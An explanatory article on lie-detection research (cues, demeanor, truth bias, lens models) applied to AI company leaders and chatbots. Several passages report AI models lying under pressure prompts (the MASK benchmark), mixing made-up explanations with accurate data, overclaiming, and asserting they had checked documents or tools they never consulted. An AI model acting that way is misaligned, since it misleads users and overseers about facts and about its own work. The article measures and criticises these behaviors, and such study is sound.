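# Judging Honesty by Demeanor: AI Leaders and AI Systems

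## What it means to judge honesty by manner

Judging honesty by demeanor means deciding whether a speaker is telling the truth from their manner, which includes their face, voice and composure or, in writing, their tone. People do this every day, and some institutions depend on it. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, the psychologists Bond and DePaulo (2006) noted that US courts barred lie-detection devices and deception experts and left the question to jurors, whom they instructed to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

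A viewer judges honesty by manner when he decides that the head of an AI company is sincere because the executive speaks softly and admits to worries in an interview. A user does the same with a chatbot after uploading a contract and asking whether it contains a termination clause. The reply is calm and specific and begins by saying that the chatbot has read the whole document, so the user believes it has. Both people may be right, but the viewer has no direct way to know what the executive thinks, and the user hasn't checked any record of which pages the software opened.

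Both cases have real counterparts. Kyrsten Sinema, then a US senator, praised Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), as smart and "shy and humble". Marcus (2024), an AI researcher and critic of the company, quoted the remark in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people*. Sinema was praising Altman's character and not quite judging his truthfulness, though the first easily leads to the second. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Fable 5, a chatbot model from the AI company Anthropic, mixed made-up explanations with accurate tables of numbers. Sánchez treats the incident as a single observation and does not estimate how often this happens.

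### Demeanor, content and context

The communication researcher Timothy Levine distinguishes cues from demeanor in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022). Cues are specific behaviors that an observer can count or time, such as a glance away, a speech error, or the number of details in a story. They usually occur together, and observers perceive them together. Levine calls such a bundle of cues a demeanor. Examples include confidence, friendliness, extroversion and apparent authenticity.

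For Levine, content is the meaning of what a speaker says, and it cannot be counted. Suppose a man describes how he spent Monday evening. An observer who counts the details in his story, such as the bar, the street and the song that was playing, is measuring a cue. So is an observer who counts only the details that could in principle be checked. An observer who asks whether the bar opens on Mondays is considering the content.

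Context is what a listener must already know to make sense of the content. Satire, for example, means nothing to people who don't know its target. Levine's other example is a journal article reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that 36% is poor, but a reader who knows the field has reason to doubt the result, because it lies three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies and few mechanisms could push people so far below chance.

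Researchers do not all draw these lines in the same place. Some list plausibility among the cues, but Levine treats it as content because a story becomes more or less plausible as the listener learns more. So whether "cues" reveal lies depends partly on what the researchers count as a cue.

The separation matters because demeanor does not always match what is going on inside a person. An honest autistic speaker may strike others as deceptive. Levine, who has no visual memory, cannot give a visually detailed account of an event he witnessed. Context can correct such mistakes, and sometimes accounts for nearly all of observers' accuracy. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), observers who saw the speakers' behavior and were also told their incentives sorted lies from truths almost perfectly. The researchers had designed those incentives to predict lying, and incentives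 outside a laboratory predict it much less reliably.

The opening cases, with some invented particulars, divide up like this:

| | Executive in an interview | Chatbot asked about a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Demeanor | Soft voice, steady gaze, readiness to admit worry | Calm, warm or confident wording |
| Content | "We tested this system for six months before release" | "I read all 40 pages and found no such clause" |
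| Context | What the tests covered, who ran them, what the company gains if people believe it | Whether the software could open the file, and what its activity log contains |

Demeanor and content are harder to separate in text than on video. "I double-checked this" is content, since it makes a claim about conduct that is either true or false. It also reassures, and a reader can easily take it as part of the tone. A model's tone comes partly from training on human approval, in which developers adjust the model toward answers that people rate highly.

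### Four questions inside one word

In November 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy, in general, the leaders of major AI companies are. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) leaves respondents to decide what "trustworthy" covers. They might consider whether the leaders mean what they say, whether what they say is true, whether they do what they promised, or whether they should hold the power they have. The May 2023 Senate hearing at which Altman and Marcus testified raises all four questions (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

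A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it when making it. Altman told the senators he feared the AI industry could "cause significant harm to the world". That statement was sincere if he believed it that day, regardless of what has happened since.

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts. At the same hearing, Altman predicted that jobs would be far better after the AI transition. Marcus answered that this technological revolution would differ from earlier ones and that sufficiently general AI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. Both men may have been sincere, but their predictions can hardly both be accurate.

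Keeping one's word means later doing what one said one would do. At a hearing in 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licenses. Two years later, in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus accused Altman of an about-face on regulation. Even if the accusation is fair, it doesn't establish that Altman was insincere in 2023, because people change their minds and come under new pressures. Someone who never meant a promise may also keep it because a regulator insists. By studying Altman's face at the hearing, a viewer could at best have learned his state of mind that day, which is weak evidence about his conduct two years later.

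Fitness to hold power is a different question because much of it depends on things outside the person. Judgment and competence matter, but so do incentives and whether anybody can overrule a bad decision. Altman told the senators to expect only a relatively small number of providers at the leading edge, and saw both benefits and dangers in that. Marcus warned of "technocracy combined with oligarchy". Neither point depends on whether any particular executive is sincere. A Pew Research Center survey comes closest to addressing this question. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Key finding* that in November 2026, 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. Someone could believe these leaders are sincere and still lack that confidence.

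### What "honest" can mean for a language model

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. If it outputs a wrong date, it most likely learned the wrong date or filled a gap with something plausible, and neither requires an aim to deceive. Whether such a program has beliefs is disputed, and without beliefs it can't be sincere or insincere in the ordinary sense. As a workable substitute, researchers can compare a model's statement with what the model represents as true when nothing pushes it toward a different answer.

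In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test models for lying separately from inaccuracy. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. To find a model's belief, they ask it a neutral question about some fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, that answer counts as the belief. If not, the model counts as having no belief on the matter, and nothing it outputs about it can count as a lie. To get the statement, they give the model a "pressure prompt", a scenario in which a false statement would serve some goal. A second model then extracts the position that each reply commits to, and a program compares the results.

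The benchmark includes the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model answers 11.4% to every neutral question about the rate, then writes 7% in a press release for a politician who wants good news. The model is lying, although its belief is accurate. A model that answers 15% to the neutral questions and also writes 15% in the press release is inaccurate but honest. If a model believes the rate is 15% but writes 11.4% to suit a client, it is also lying by this definition, even though the statement is true.

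The benchmark has about 1,500 such examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure they use, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier false statement. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none of those whose results they display was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so its percentages are out of date.

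Newer models of similar ability can still differ in honesty. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Two models whose overall scores differed by only 0.16 points had overclaiming rates of 9.7% and 32.6%.

The definition is weak on intent. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios but do not check for it in each reply, so a skeptic can say that a model writing a misleading press release on request is just playing a part. They partially answer this objection with a test of one model, GPT-4o. When they took it out of its role and followed up on what it had just written, its replies about whether it had lied agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. MASK also covers only false statements, not deception by omission.

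It also doesn't cover the chatbot that claimed to have read the contract. That chatbot made a claim without support, which can happen whether or not the answer is correct. Bronder (2026) isolated this problem in *Why Didn't It Check?*, using small puzzles that each lacked one decisive entry. The instructions prohibited guessing, and a single tool request would have supplied the entry. Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer without making the request in 33 of 512 first responses, while a Gemma 4 model made the request every time. In a smaller run of 64 puzzles, 21 answers lacked support, and 11 of those were right by luck. These results come from two setups on artificial tasks, so they don't show how often everyday chatbots skip a check. They do show that a correct answer doesn't prove the model checked, whereas the record of tool requests shows directly whether it did.

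### How a lie-detection experiment works

Most of the evidence about human speakers comes from one experimental design. Researchers arrange for some people to tell the truth and others to lie, so they know which statements are true. Other people then watch, hear or read the statements and sort them into truths and lies. Bond and DePaulo call the people who make the statements senders and the people who judge them receivers, but they can also be called speakers and observers.

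Usually half of the statements are true, so guessing scores 50%. If an observer who can't tell lies from truths calls a fraction *p* of all statements honest, that observer gets *p* of the truths right and 1 − *p* of the lies right, for an overall score of ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½. Trusting and cynical observers therefore both score 50%, and a score reliably above that has to come from telling lies and truths apart. If nine statements in ten were true, an observer who believed everything would score 90% with no skill. For a similar reason, Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which observers judged only lies or only truths. Some experiments instead collect ratings of honesty on a scale and measure skill by the gap between the average rating of truths and the average rating of lies.

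Bond and DePaulo also restricted their review to observers who judged strangers in real time after a brief encounter, without a polygraph or training. Across 206 documents and 24,483 observers, the observers were correct 54% of the time on average.

The experimental design introduces a distortion because asking people to look for lies makes them think about lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* presents the view that without such a prompt, people often don't consider deception at all, and they then catch almost no lies as they happen. Lies are also far more common in the laboratory than in most conversation. On this view, the experiments make observers more alert than they would be watching television.

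### Why the question matters for AI

In most other respects, people in the laboratory judge speakers much as the public judges the heads of AI companies, by watching a few minutes of video of someone unfamiliar, without aids. But unlike the public, researchers know which statements are true. When Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, nobody watching could inspect the tests or the model. Marcus told the same senators that even the makers of these systems don't entirely understand how they work, and summed up the industry's preferred plan as "trust us. But why should we?" The lawmakers who would write the rules were forming impressions too. Altman dined with dozens of them on the eve of the hearing, and several said his comments impressed them, according to Fortune (2023).

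Altman agreed at the hearing that independent audits were important, and said users are fairly sophisticated and know they have to check what a model produces. He also worried that as models improve, users will apply less of "their own discriminating thought process". Users bear the consequences when they check less. Sánchez tested leading models from six companies on financial questions, with the relevant documents mixed in among irrelevant ones. On questions that required five linked look-ups, the models were right between 38% and 71% of the time. An analyst who signs a memo based on such an answer is accountable for it, while the model faces no penalty.

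## How little lying changes behavior

### Why a lie might show

Observers are right only 54% of the time, possibly because lying causes few noticeable changes in behavior. Many theories of lie detection predict otherwise. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, calls them "cue theories" and finds the same reasoning in all of them. Lying puts people in a different state of mind from telling the truth, that state changes how they behave, and so an observer can detect the lie from the behavior at least some of the time. The theories disagree mainly about which state of mind matters.

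The psychologist Paul Ekman explains changes in a liar's behavior mainly by emotion. A liar may feel guilty, afraid of getting caught, or pleased at fooling someone, and the feeling can show in the face or voice, which researchers call leakage. The idea goes back to Darwin, who doubted that people could easily suppress a strong emotion on purpose. The psychologist Aldert Vrij stresses mental effort. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent, so Vrij adds to the speaker's mental load in interviews, hoping the strain will show. Liars may also try too hard to look honest, for instance by sitting unnaturally still.

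But honest people can be in any of these states. An innocent suspect is also afraid, an honest witness may strain to remember, and nearly everyone tries to make a good impression. Bella DePaulo, who co-wrote the accuracy review behind the 54% figure, bases her theory on this similarity between liars and truth-tellers.

Even when lying changes someone's state of mind, their behavior may barely change. Suppose, for illustration, that lying and nervousness have a fairly strong correlation of .4, and so do nervousness and fidgeting. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) If lying affects fidgeting only by making people nervous, the correlation between lying and fidgeting is .4 × .4, or .16, which is weak.

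### What lying does to single cues

In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues published the review that most later work depends on. They collected 1,338 estimates from 120 studies of how 158 cues differ between lies and truths. Most of the cues had no reliable relation to lying, and most of the rest had a weak one.

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used these data in a lens model, which separates how informative cues are from how well observers use them. Some of its figures for actual lying appear below, with a minus sign where liars show less of the cue.

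| Cue | Correlation with lying | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | .00 | 32 |
| Smiling | .00 | 27 |
| Posture shifts | .02 | 29 |
| Blinking | .03 | 17 |
| Gaze aversion | .05 | 6 |
| Seeming nervous | .12 | 16 |
| Voice pitch | .14 | 12 |
| Sounding uncertain | .14 | 10 |
| Amount of detail | −.20 | 24 |
| Sounding direct ("vocal immediacy") | −.30 | 7 |

Each correlation *r* can be converted into the accuracy of a judge who relies on that cue alone. The gap between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations, is *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²). If half the statements are lies and the cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a judge who uses the best possible cutoff will be right Φ(*d*/2) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For amount of detail, *d* is about 0.41 and accuracy is 58%. For gaze aversion, accuracy is 52%. The best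 cue in the table, sounding direct, would give 62%, but that estimate comes from only 373 speakers, and the cue is an impression formed by raters, which is harder to define than a count of blinks.

The exact values are somewhat uncertain. Levine's figure for detail, also from the 2003 review, is equivalent to a correlation of about −.15. The zeros are more reliable. The eye contact result comes from almost 1,500 speakers, so if liars avoided eye contact enough to help detect lies, it should have shown up by now.

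The cues in the table with some signal concern what people say and how they sound, more than what their faces and bodies do. One exception outside the table is the pupil, which tends to widen during a lie. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* found this again when participants hid or faked a playing card in front of a person trying to read their eyes. The study recorded the widening with eye-tracking equipment, which someone watching a television interview doesn't have.

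### Effects that shrink

Even these weak results may be overestimates. Levine compared successive reviews of the same cues and found that effects tend to shrink as evidence accumulates. In 1981, the estimated difference in voice pitch between lies and truths was 2.26 standard deviations, which would have made pitch an excellent lie detector. By 2003 it was 0.21, and in a smaller review a few years later it was 0.18. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39.

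Gaps can be much larger in single experiments. In 1985, deTurck and Miller ran a study that Levine considers unusually realistic and rigorous, designed to separate the effects of lying from those of arousal. They found six cues that distinguished liars, with gaps between 0.72 and 1.18. In the 2003 review, the closest matches to those cues have gaps between 0.00 and 0.17.

Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how a research literature can produce this pattern. If an experiment compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue whose true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, the usual statistical test counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds about 0.64 standard deviations. Roughly one such experiment in ten will find a significant difference. If only those experiments are published, the published effect will be at least three times the real one. Luke concluded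 that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated the apparent effects of many cues, and that the evidence is too imprecise to tell which effects are real.

However, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) reviewed 125 documents, 33 of them unpublished, and found that lies were just as detectable in the unpublished work. That makes it less likely that journals' preferences explain everything. It doesn't rule out inflation within a study, where a researcher measures many behaviors and emphasizes the ones that worked.

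### Many cues at once

Cues that are weak individually might be useful in combination. In their 2014 review, Hartwig and Bond collected every study they could find that had predicted lying statistically from two or more cues, which gave them 144 samples of speakers and 26,866 messages. The typical study combined about ten cues, and almost half of all the cues concerned the content of speech.

On average, the combined cues had a correlation of .52 with lying. But the researchers had fitted each formula to statements they already knew to be true or false, so each also reflected chance features of those statements. When Hartwig and Bond estimated how the formulas would do on new statements, the correlation dropped to .42, which corresponds to a gap of 0.93 standard deviations between lies and truths and an accuracy of 67.86%. The uncorrected correlation would correspond to an accuracy of about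 73%.

So lies are more detectable than the 54% score of human observers suggests, but the comparison favors the formulas. They need a large set of lies and truths told in similar situations, each already labeled. Someone meeting a stranger or watching an executive on a podcast has nothing like that.

Adding cues also helped less than one might hope. In the samples that reported it, the strongest single cue had an average correlation of .43 with lying, while hardly any cue in the table above exceeds .20. The difference is probably partly because researchers can identify the strongest cue only after seeing the results, and it varies from study to study. A cue that works well in one experiment and disappears in the next will have a weak average, which is the erratic behavior Levine describes.

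#### Do high stakes help?

Hartwig and Bond found that strong motivation and emotion made little difference to how well behavior predicted lying. Critics of laboratory research often argue that lies told under pressure should be easier to catch because emotion gives liars away, whereas a student who lies for course credit risks nothing. In 16 of the samples, speakers were highly motivated, and most were lying to cover up a crime. The combined cues predicted those lies with a correlation of .55, against .48 for moderately motivated speakers and .54 for speakers with no special motive. The correlation was .55 with strong emotion and .51 without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

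Their explanation is that pressure affects liars and truthful people alike. A police interview frightens the innocent as well as the guilty, and Bond and DePaulo had already found that highly motivated speakers look more deceptive whether or not they are lying. The same should hold for a chief executive defending a product, who has a lot to lose even if the defense is true.

Sixteen samples is not many, and Hartwig and Bond measured only how detectable the lies were, so high-stakes lies could still produce different cues from trivial ones. But the result does undercut a common defense of cue theories, which is that an expected cue failed to appear because the stakes were too low. That is hard to say of a suspect in a criminal investigation. Levine also points out that the evidence for low stakes is often just the missing cue, and by that reasoning no result could ever count against the theory.

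#### Matsumoto's clusters

The psychologist David Matsumoto thinks the field has been too quick to give up on nonverbal behavior. Skeptics rely heavily on the 2003 review, which tested cues one at a time, and Matsumoto argues that combinations of nonverbal cues may be highly useful even where single cues are not. Matsumoto has a commercial interest in this argument, since Levine lists Matsumoto's company, Humintell, among the businesses that sell products and workshops to people who want to detect lies. That is a reason to check the argument, but its mathematics is sound. Ten cues that each have a correlation of .15 with lying, and are unrelated to one another, would have a combined correlation of .47, which would mean roughly 70% accuracy.

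In the podcast episode *Can behavior clusters help determine a lie?* (2025), the host asked Levine about Matsumoto's claim. Levine's 2018 article had already described the main difficulty: cues tend to occur together, so each extra cue mostly repeats information from the others. If the same ten cues had correlations of .5 with each other, their combined correlation with lying would be only .20, and accuracy would fall to 58%. How much clusters can add therefore depends on how much real cues overlap and on whether the same cluster works a second time. The best-known cluster has replicated poorly.

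Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studies a high-stakes kind of lie: public appeals for the return of a missing relative by people who turn out to have killed that relative. Ten Brinke's team once told honest appeals from deceptive ones with 90% accuracy by combining a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language. The findings didn't carry over when ten Brinke tried them on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*. This is one cluster of cues in one kind of case, so others may hold up better. But because the 90% figure came from the original cases, it doesn't show that the cluster reveals lies. Any such claim needs a test on people who had no part in building the cluster.

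### Software that reads statements

Software can weigh far more features than a human coder, and it doesn't get tired. In a typical project, researchers collect statements labeled true or false, convert the words into numbers, train a program on some of them and test it on others. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 25 years of this work and pooled the results of 3,653 programs. Average accuracy, adjusted to an even split of lies and truths, was 74.4%.

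That is well above the accuracy of human observers and slightly above the 67.86% for combined cues. Other methods have similar accuracy. Trained people who score statements by hand for qualities such as realistic detail reach about 70%, and interviews designed to increase mental load reach about 71%. Loconte and colleagues suspect a limit of 70–75%, which current research practices are unlikely to raise.

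The figure for everyday use would probably be lower. Programs did about five points worse when researchers tested them on a different dataset from the one used in training, and only 24% of the programs were tested this way. Programs trained on data from in-person experiments did 18.5 points worse than those trained on data from online experiments. About 42% of the reports concerned fake reviews, which have little in common with a chief executive's answer to a journalist. The programs also did poorly when one kind of statement was much more common than the other. If 90% of statements were of one kind, their expected accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

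The labels are a more basic problem. Only 36 of the 289 reports used tasks in which researchers could verify each statement, such as describing a video that the researchers had also seen. In 75 reports, the researchers inferred which statements were lies from other signs, in some cases from the opinions of human raters. A program trained on those opinions learns what people find suspicious, which the 54% figure suggests is a poor guide to lying. Bad labels also limit any program's measured accuracy. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector will appear to be right 80% of the time.

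More advanced language technology had not raised accuracy much. Large language models did about one point worse than simple statistical methods, while an earlier generation of language models did about three and a half points better. The review doesn't settle what the strongest current models could do, because its large-model result comes from only 12 reports and its examples of such models, which include GPT-4.5 and Llama-2, are old by the standards of late 2026. If accuracy is limited because liars leave few traces in their words, a better model won't overcome that limit by looking for traces. A model that checked the statement against other facts might, but it would then be judging content. These findings concern statements by people, and false statements by chatbots may differ in other ways.

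### Does Sam Altman look up when he overstates?

*Sam Altman Allegedly Has a Very Specific Tell Every Time He Lies* (Al-Sibai, 2025), an article on the news site Futurism, reported Gary Marcus's claim that when Altman says things he can't deliver, or that aren't the full truth, "he often looks up at the sky". The evidence was a clip from a February 2025 interview in Japan, in which Altman said that GPT-4 had surprised the world and that the step to GPT-5 would be similar. He looked up and away twice while saying this, then again as he began to describe how capable the models were becoming. GPT-5 came out months later, and many users thought it was worse than the model it replaced.

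The claim could be true. The studies above average over many people, and an average of zero doesn't rule out one man having a habit that gives him away. But to show that Altman has such a habit, Marcus would need to know how often Altman looks up when he is telling the truth.

Suppose someone took 200 sentences at random from a year of Altman's interviews, 100 accurate and 100 overstated. One team would mark the upward glances with the sound off, while another sorted the sentences from a transcript without seeing the video. If Altman looked up during 60 of the overstatements and 10 of the accurate sentences, Marcus would have evidence that the glance is linked to overstatement. If the counts were 31 and 30, the glance would be a habit of speech. Al-Sibai reports no such count. In the clip, one of the two sentences with the glances was about GPT-4 surprising the world, which is a fair description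 of what happened, so the glance may accompany accurate statements too.

People look up a lot when they are being honest. *The Eyes Don't Have It* (Wiseman, Watt and colleagues, 2012) tested a popular belief from neuro-linguistic programming, a self-improvement method, that liars look up to their right and truth-tellers look up to their left. The researchers filmed 32 people twice, once truthfully describing how they had put a phone in a desk drawer, and once claiming to have put it there when they had hidden it. Two coders then counted eye movements with the sound removed. Upward looks to either side totaled about seven a minute for the truth and six a minute for the lie. The coders counted four kinds of look, and none of the differences between truth and lie was statistically significant.

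The researchers also taught the supposed pattern to 21 people, who then judged 32 of the interviews. They got 16.3 right on average, compared with 16.6 for an untrained group. Guessing would average 16. The researchers then coded 52 real appeals for missing relatives, half of them made by people who were lying, according to strong evidence. Upward glances were rare in both groups, and their frequency again did not differ significantly.

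None of this tests Marcus's claim directly. Wiseman and colleagues compared glances to the left and right and didn't count looks straight up, which may be closer to what Marcus means by "at the sky". Their subjects were mostly students and distressed relatives, not executives with long interview experience. But the study does provide a base rate. If honest people glance upward several times a minute while recalling what was in a drawer, three glances in part of an interview are roughly what to expect from anyone.

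The choice of clip matters too, because Marcus picked it after GPT-5 had come out and disappointed people, and he had many hours of Altman interviews to choose from. With that much footage, anyone can find a clip in which Altman looks up before a claim that later fails, or one in which he makes some other gesture, such as scratching his nose. The word "often" also makes the theory harder to disprove, since a bold claim without a glance doesn't contradict it. Al-Sibai noted that in the same interview, Altman did not look up when he made arguably his boldest claim, that OpenAI wanted to combine its models into one, "the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at about human level). Marcus also described Altman as making these predictions "with absolute conviction", which is hard to reconcile with a visible sign of doubt.

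Altman may have believed his prediction about GPT-5, so even a perfect record of his eye movements would not show whether he was lying. Marcus's accusation is narrower than the headline. He wrote that Altman "wasn't saying something he knew to be true" and was bluffing, which describes someone who claims more than he knows, much like the chatbot that vouches for a document it never opened. Al-Sibai offers a kinder reading, that Altman was selling investors a vision of the future. To choose between these readings, one would want to know how OpenAI's tests of the unfinished model looked in February 2025 and what Altman had heard about them. Without that information, nobody can tell whether his statement was a lie or an honest mistake, so nobody can judge whether it was correct to read his glance as a sign of lying.

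## How observers decide whom to believe

Observers in lie-detection experiments tend to believe what they hear. Bond and DePaulo found that observers correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, an average of 54%. They called about 57% of statements truthful, although in most of the studies only half were.

The average score changes little from one study to the next. Among 292 groups of observers who sorted statements into lies and truths, the best scored 73% and the worst 31%, but scores varied widely only among groups that had made few judgments, where luck mattered more. The group that made the most judgments, over 10,000, scored 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo think the occasional report of 70% accuracy is most likely due to random variation.

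Observers judge honesty better from sound than from video. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who watched with sound. So a viewer who studies an executive's face in an interview probably gains very little over someone who reads the transcript.

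An accuracy of 54% is not negligible by the standards of social psychology. Truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects in the field. But that standard deviation measures how much observers differ from one another, so the comparison doesn't help someone judge whether a particular statement is true. In studies with equal numbers of lies and truths, observers were right 54% of the time when they called a statement true and 56% of the time when they called it a lie.

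### Wrong cues or weak cues

Surveys suggest that observers score low because they look for the wrong signs. In 51 of 58 countries, people most often named avoiding eye contact as a sign of lying, though it has almost no relation to lying. If that is the reason, teaching observers the right signs should help.

Hartwig and Bond tested this explanation with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge from uncertain signs. A doctor who estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer is making a judgment of this kind. The doctor may go wrong because the symptoms reveal little, because the doctor reads the same symptoms differently on different days, or because the doctor gives weight to the wrong ones. In the lens model, each of these problems has its own number, and accuracy is the product:

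.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

- The .21 is accuracy, meaning the correlation between whether speakers lied and whether observers judged them to be lying.
- The .36 is how well cues predict lying. Researchers fit a formula that weights the cues as well as possible, then correlate its predictions with who really lied. This figure comes from 59 samples of speakers.
- The .63 is how well cues predict the verdict. Researchers fit a second formula, this time to the observers' judgments. The figure comes from 30 samples, and it falls short of 1 because observers are inconsistent and react to things that nobody measured.
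- The .93 is how well the two formulas match. It is high when the speakers whom the first formula marks as likely liars are also the ones whom the second formula marks as likely to be disbelieved.

The match was surprisingly high, which means that observers give the cues roughly the right relative weight and fail mainly because the cues are weak. A perfect match of 1 would raise accuracy only from .21 to .23. If the cues to lying were as informative as those in other kinds of judgment, which average .80 rather than .36, the same observers would reach .47.

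The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it indirectly. They divided .21 by the product of .36 and .63, figures that come from different sets of studies, and assumed that whatever the two formulas missed was unrelated. When they allowed for the small relation typical in other fields, the match fell to between .73 and .86. Their later, larger review put the predictive power of combined cues at .42 instead of .36, which would imply a match of about .79. Even at the low end of these estimates, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27.

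### What makes a speaker seem deceptive

To learn what observers react to, Hartwig and Bond collected 128 documents in which researchers had recorded cues from speakers and other people had judged the speakers' honesty. They calculated how strongly each cue correlated with those judgments, rather than relying on observers' own accounts. Some of these correlations appear below, next to each cue's correlation with actual lying. A minus sign means that people who showed more of the cue seemed less deceptive or lied less often.

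| Cue | Correlation with being judged deceptive | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seeming ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Telling a plausible story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Having a pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Sounding uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Being cooperative | −.41 | −.32 |
| Giving details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Making eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

Observers judge a speaker deceptive if the speaker seems incompetent, uncertain or ambivalent. Eye contact affects their judgments much less than people say it does in surveys, so people evidently don't know what sways them. When asked, they may fall back on the common theory that liars feel guilty and look away.

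For most cues, observers react in the right direction but too strongly. Across 57 cues, the average strength of a cue's correlation was .25 with observers' verdicts and .09 with actual lying. The two correlations differed significantly for 22 cues, all of which were more strongly related to the verdict than to lying. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down the verdict correlations to offset this overreaction, the difference remained significant only for arm movements.

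Competence seems to be a large exception. Of the cues in the table, it has the strongest relation to observers' verdicts, but it has almost no relation to lying. The second figure comes from only three studies with 90 speakers, which may be why the gap isn't statistically significant. If the gap is real, it favors people who speak in public for a living. A chief executive who has given hundreds of interviews will seem competent in most of them, including those in which he overstates what his product can do.

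Fear of being disbelieved can work against a speaker. Bond and DePaulo argue that people excuse their own lies as small and practical but imagine other liars as tormented by guilt, so an anxious speaker looks to them like a liar. Observers who watched silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed and 47% of those who did. When observers heard only sound, the motive made no difference. Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that this image of the guilty liar influences judgments less than Bond and DePaulo supposed, though seeming nervous still counts against a speaker (.30).

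### Believing by default

Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements honest than actually are. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, it arises because people by default believe what they hear unless a "trigger" makes them suspicious. In an experiment, the trigger is the researcher asking whether the speaker is lying.

So the 57% probably understates how much people trust each other outside the laboratory. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine gives an example from psychology experiments. Researchers often employ assistants who pose as ordinary participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

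Levine doesn't regard the truth default as a defect. Most communication is honest, and most lies do little harm, so people usually benefit from believing others. Experiments obscure this benefit because half the statements in them are usually lies, as was the case for 343 of the 384 groups of observers in Bond and DePaulo's review. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes that review using truth-default theory, and the even split between truths and lies is one of its main topics.

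Bond and DePaulo found that observers correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If a share *t* of statements is true and observers keep that accuracy, they will be right .61*t* + .47(1 − *t*) of the time. That is 54% when half the statements are true and about 60% when nine in ten are. In the second case, observers who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, but they would miss every lie. Believing everything is therefore a bad policy when one of those lies could do serious harm.

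Other researchers explain truth bias differently. Bond and DePaulo emphasize the social consequences of an accusation, because calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. This fits the finding that people are especially reluctant to disbelieve someone they have dealt with. Observers who were talking with the speaker judged 65% of statements truthful, compared with about 56% for third parties. In direct comparisons, the people in the conversation were no better at telling lies from truths. The lawmakers who dined with Sam Altman before the 2023 Senate hearing also formed their impressions while dealing with the speaker in person. *The Source of the Truth Bias* attributes the bias to the statement itself. In the last of its four experiments, the bias depended on whether people found a statement internally consistent. These explanations can all be partly right.

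Truth bias also has exceptions. In *Deceptively simple*, 51 people took turns lying and judging. Their overall accuracy was the usual 54%, but they called only 47% of statements truthful and judged lies more accurately (57%) than truths (51%). Perhaps people who have just been lying suspect others more readily, which would fit Levine's idea of a trigger.

Levine thinks suspicion helps people catch lies they would miss by default but makes them worse at recognizing truths, so on average the gains and losses cancel. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reported a worse result. Some participants squinted while watching videos, to put them in a distrustful frame of mind, and they rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. The paper attributed this partly to false beliefs about cues to lying. Levine objects that cues such as blinking and averted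 gaze have no relation to lying, so relying on them should lower accuracy only to chance. The first of the two experiments used only eight videos, and Levine suspects that results like this one reflect a few unusual speakers.

### Who is good at it

In a second review, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo looked for people who are good at detecting lies. Hartwig and Bond summarize the review as finding that individuals barely differ in this ability. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reported the same result in two more studies. In the first, the speakers used a foreign language, so observers could learn less from the words. In the second, native German speakers judged a larger set of speakers.

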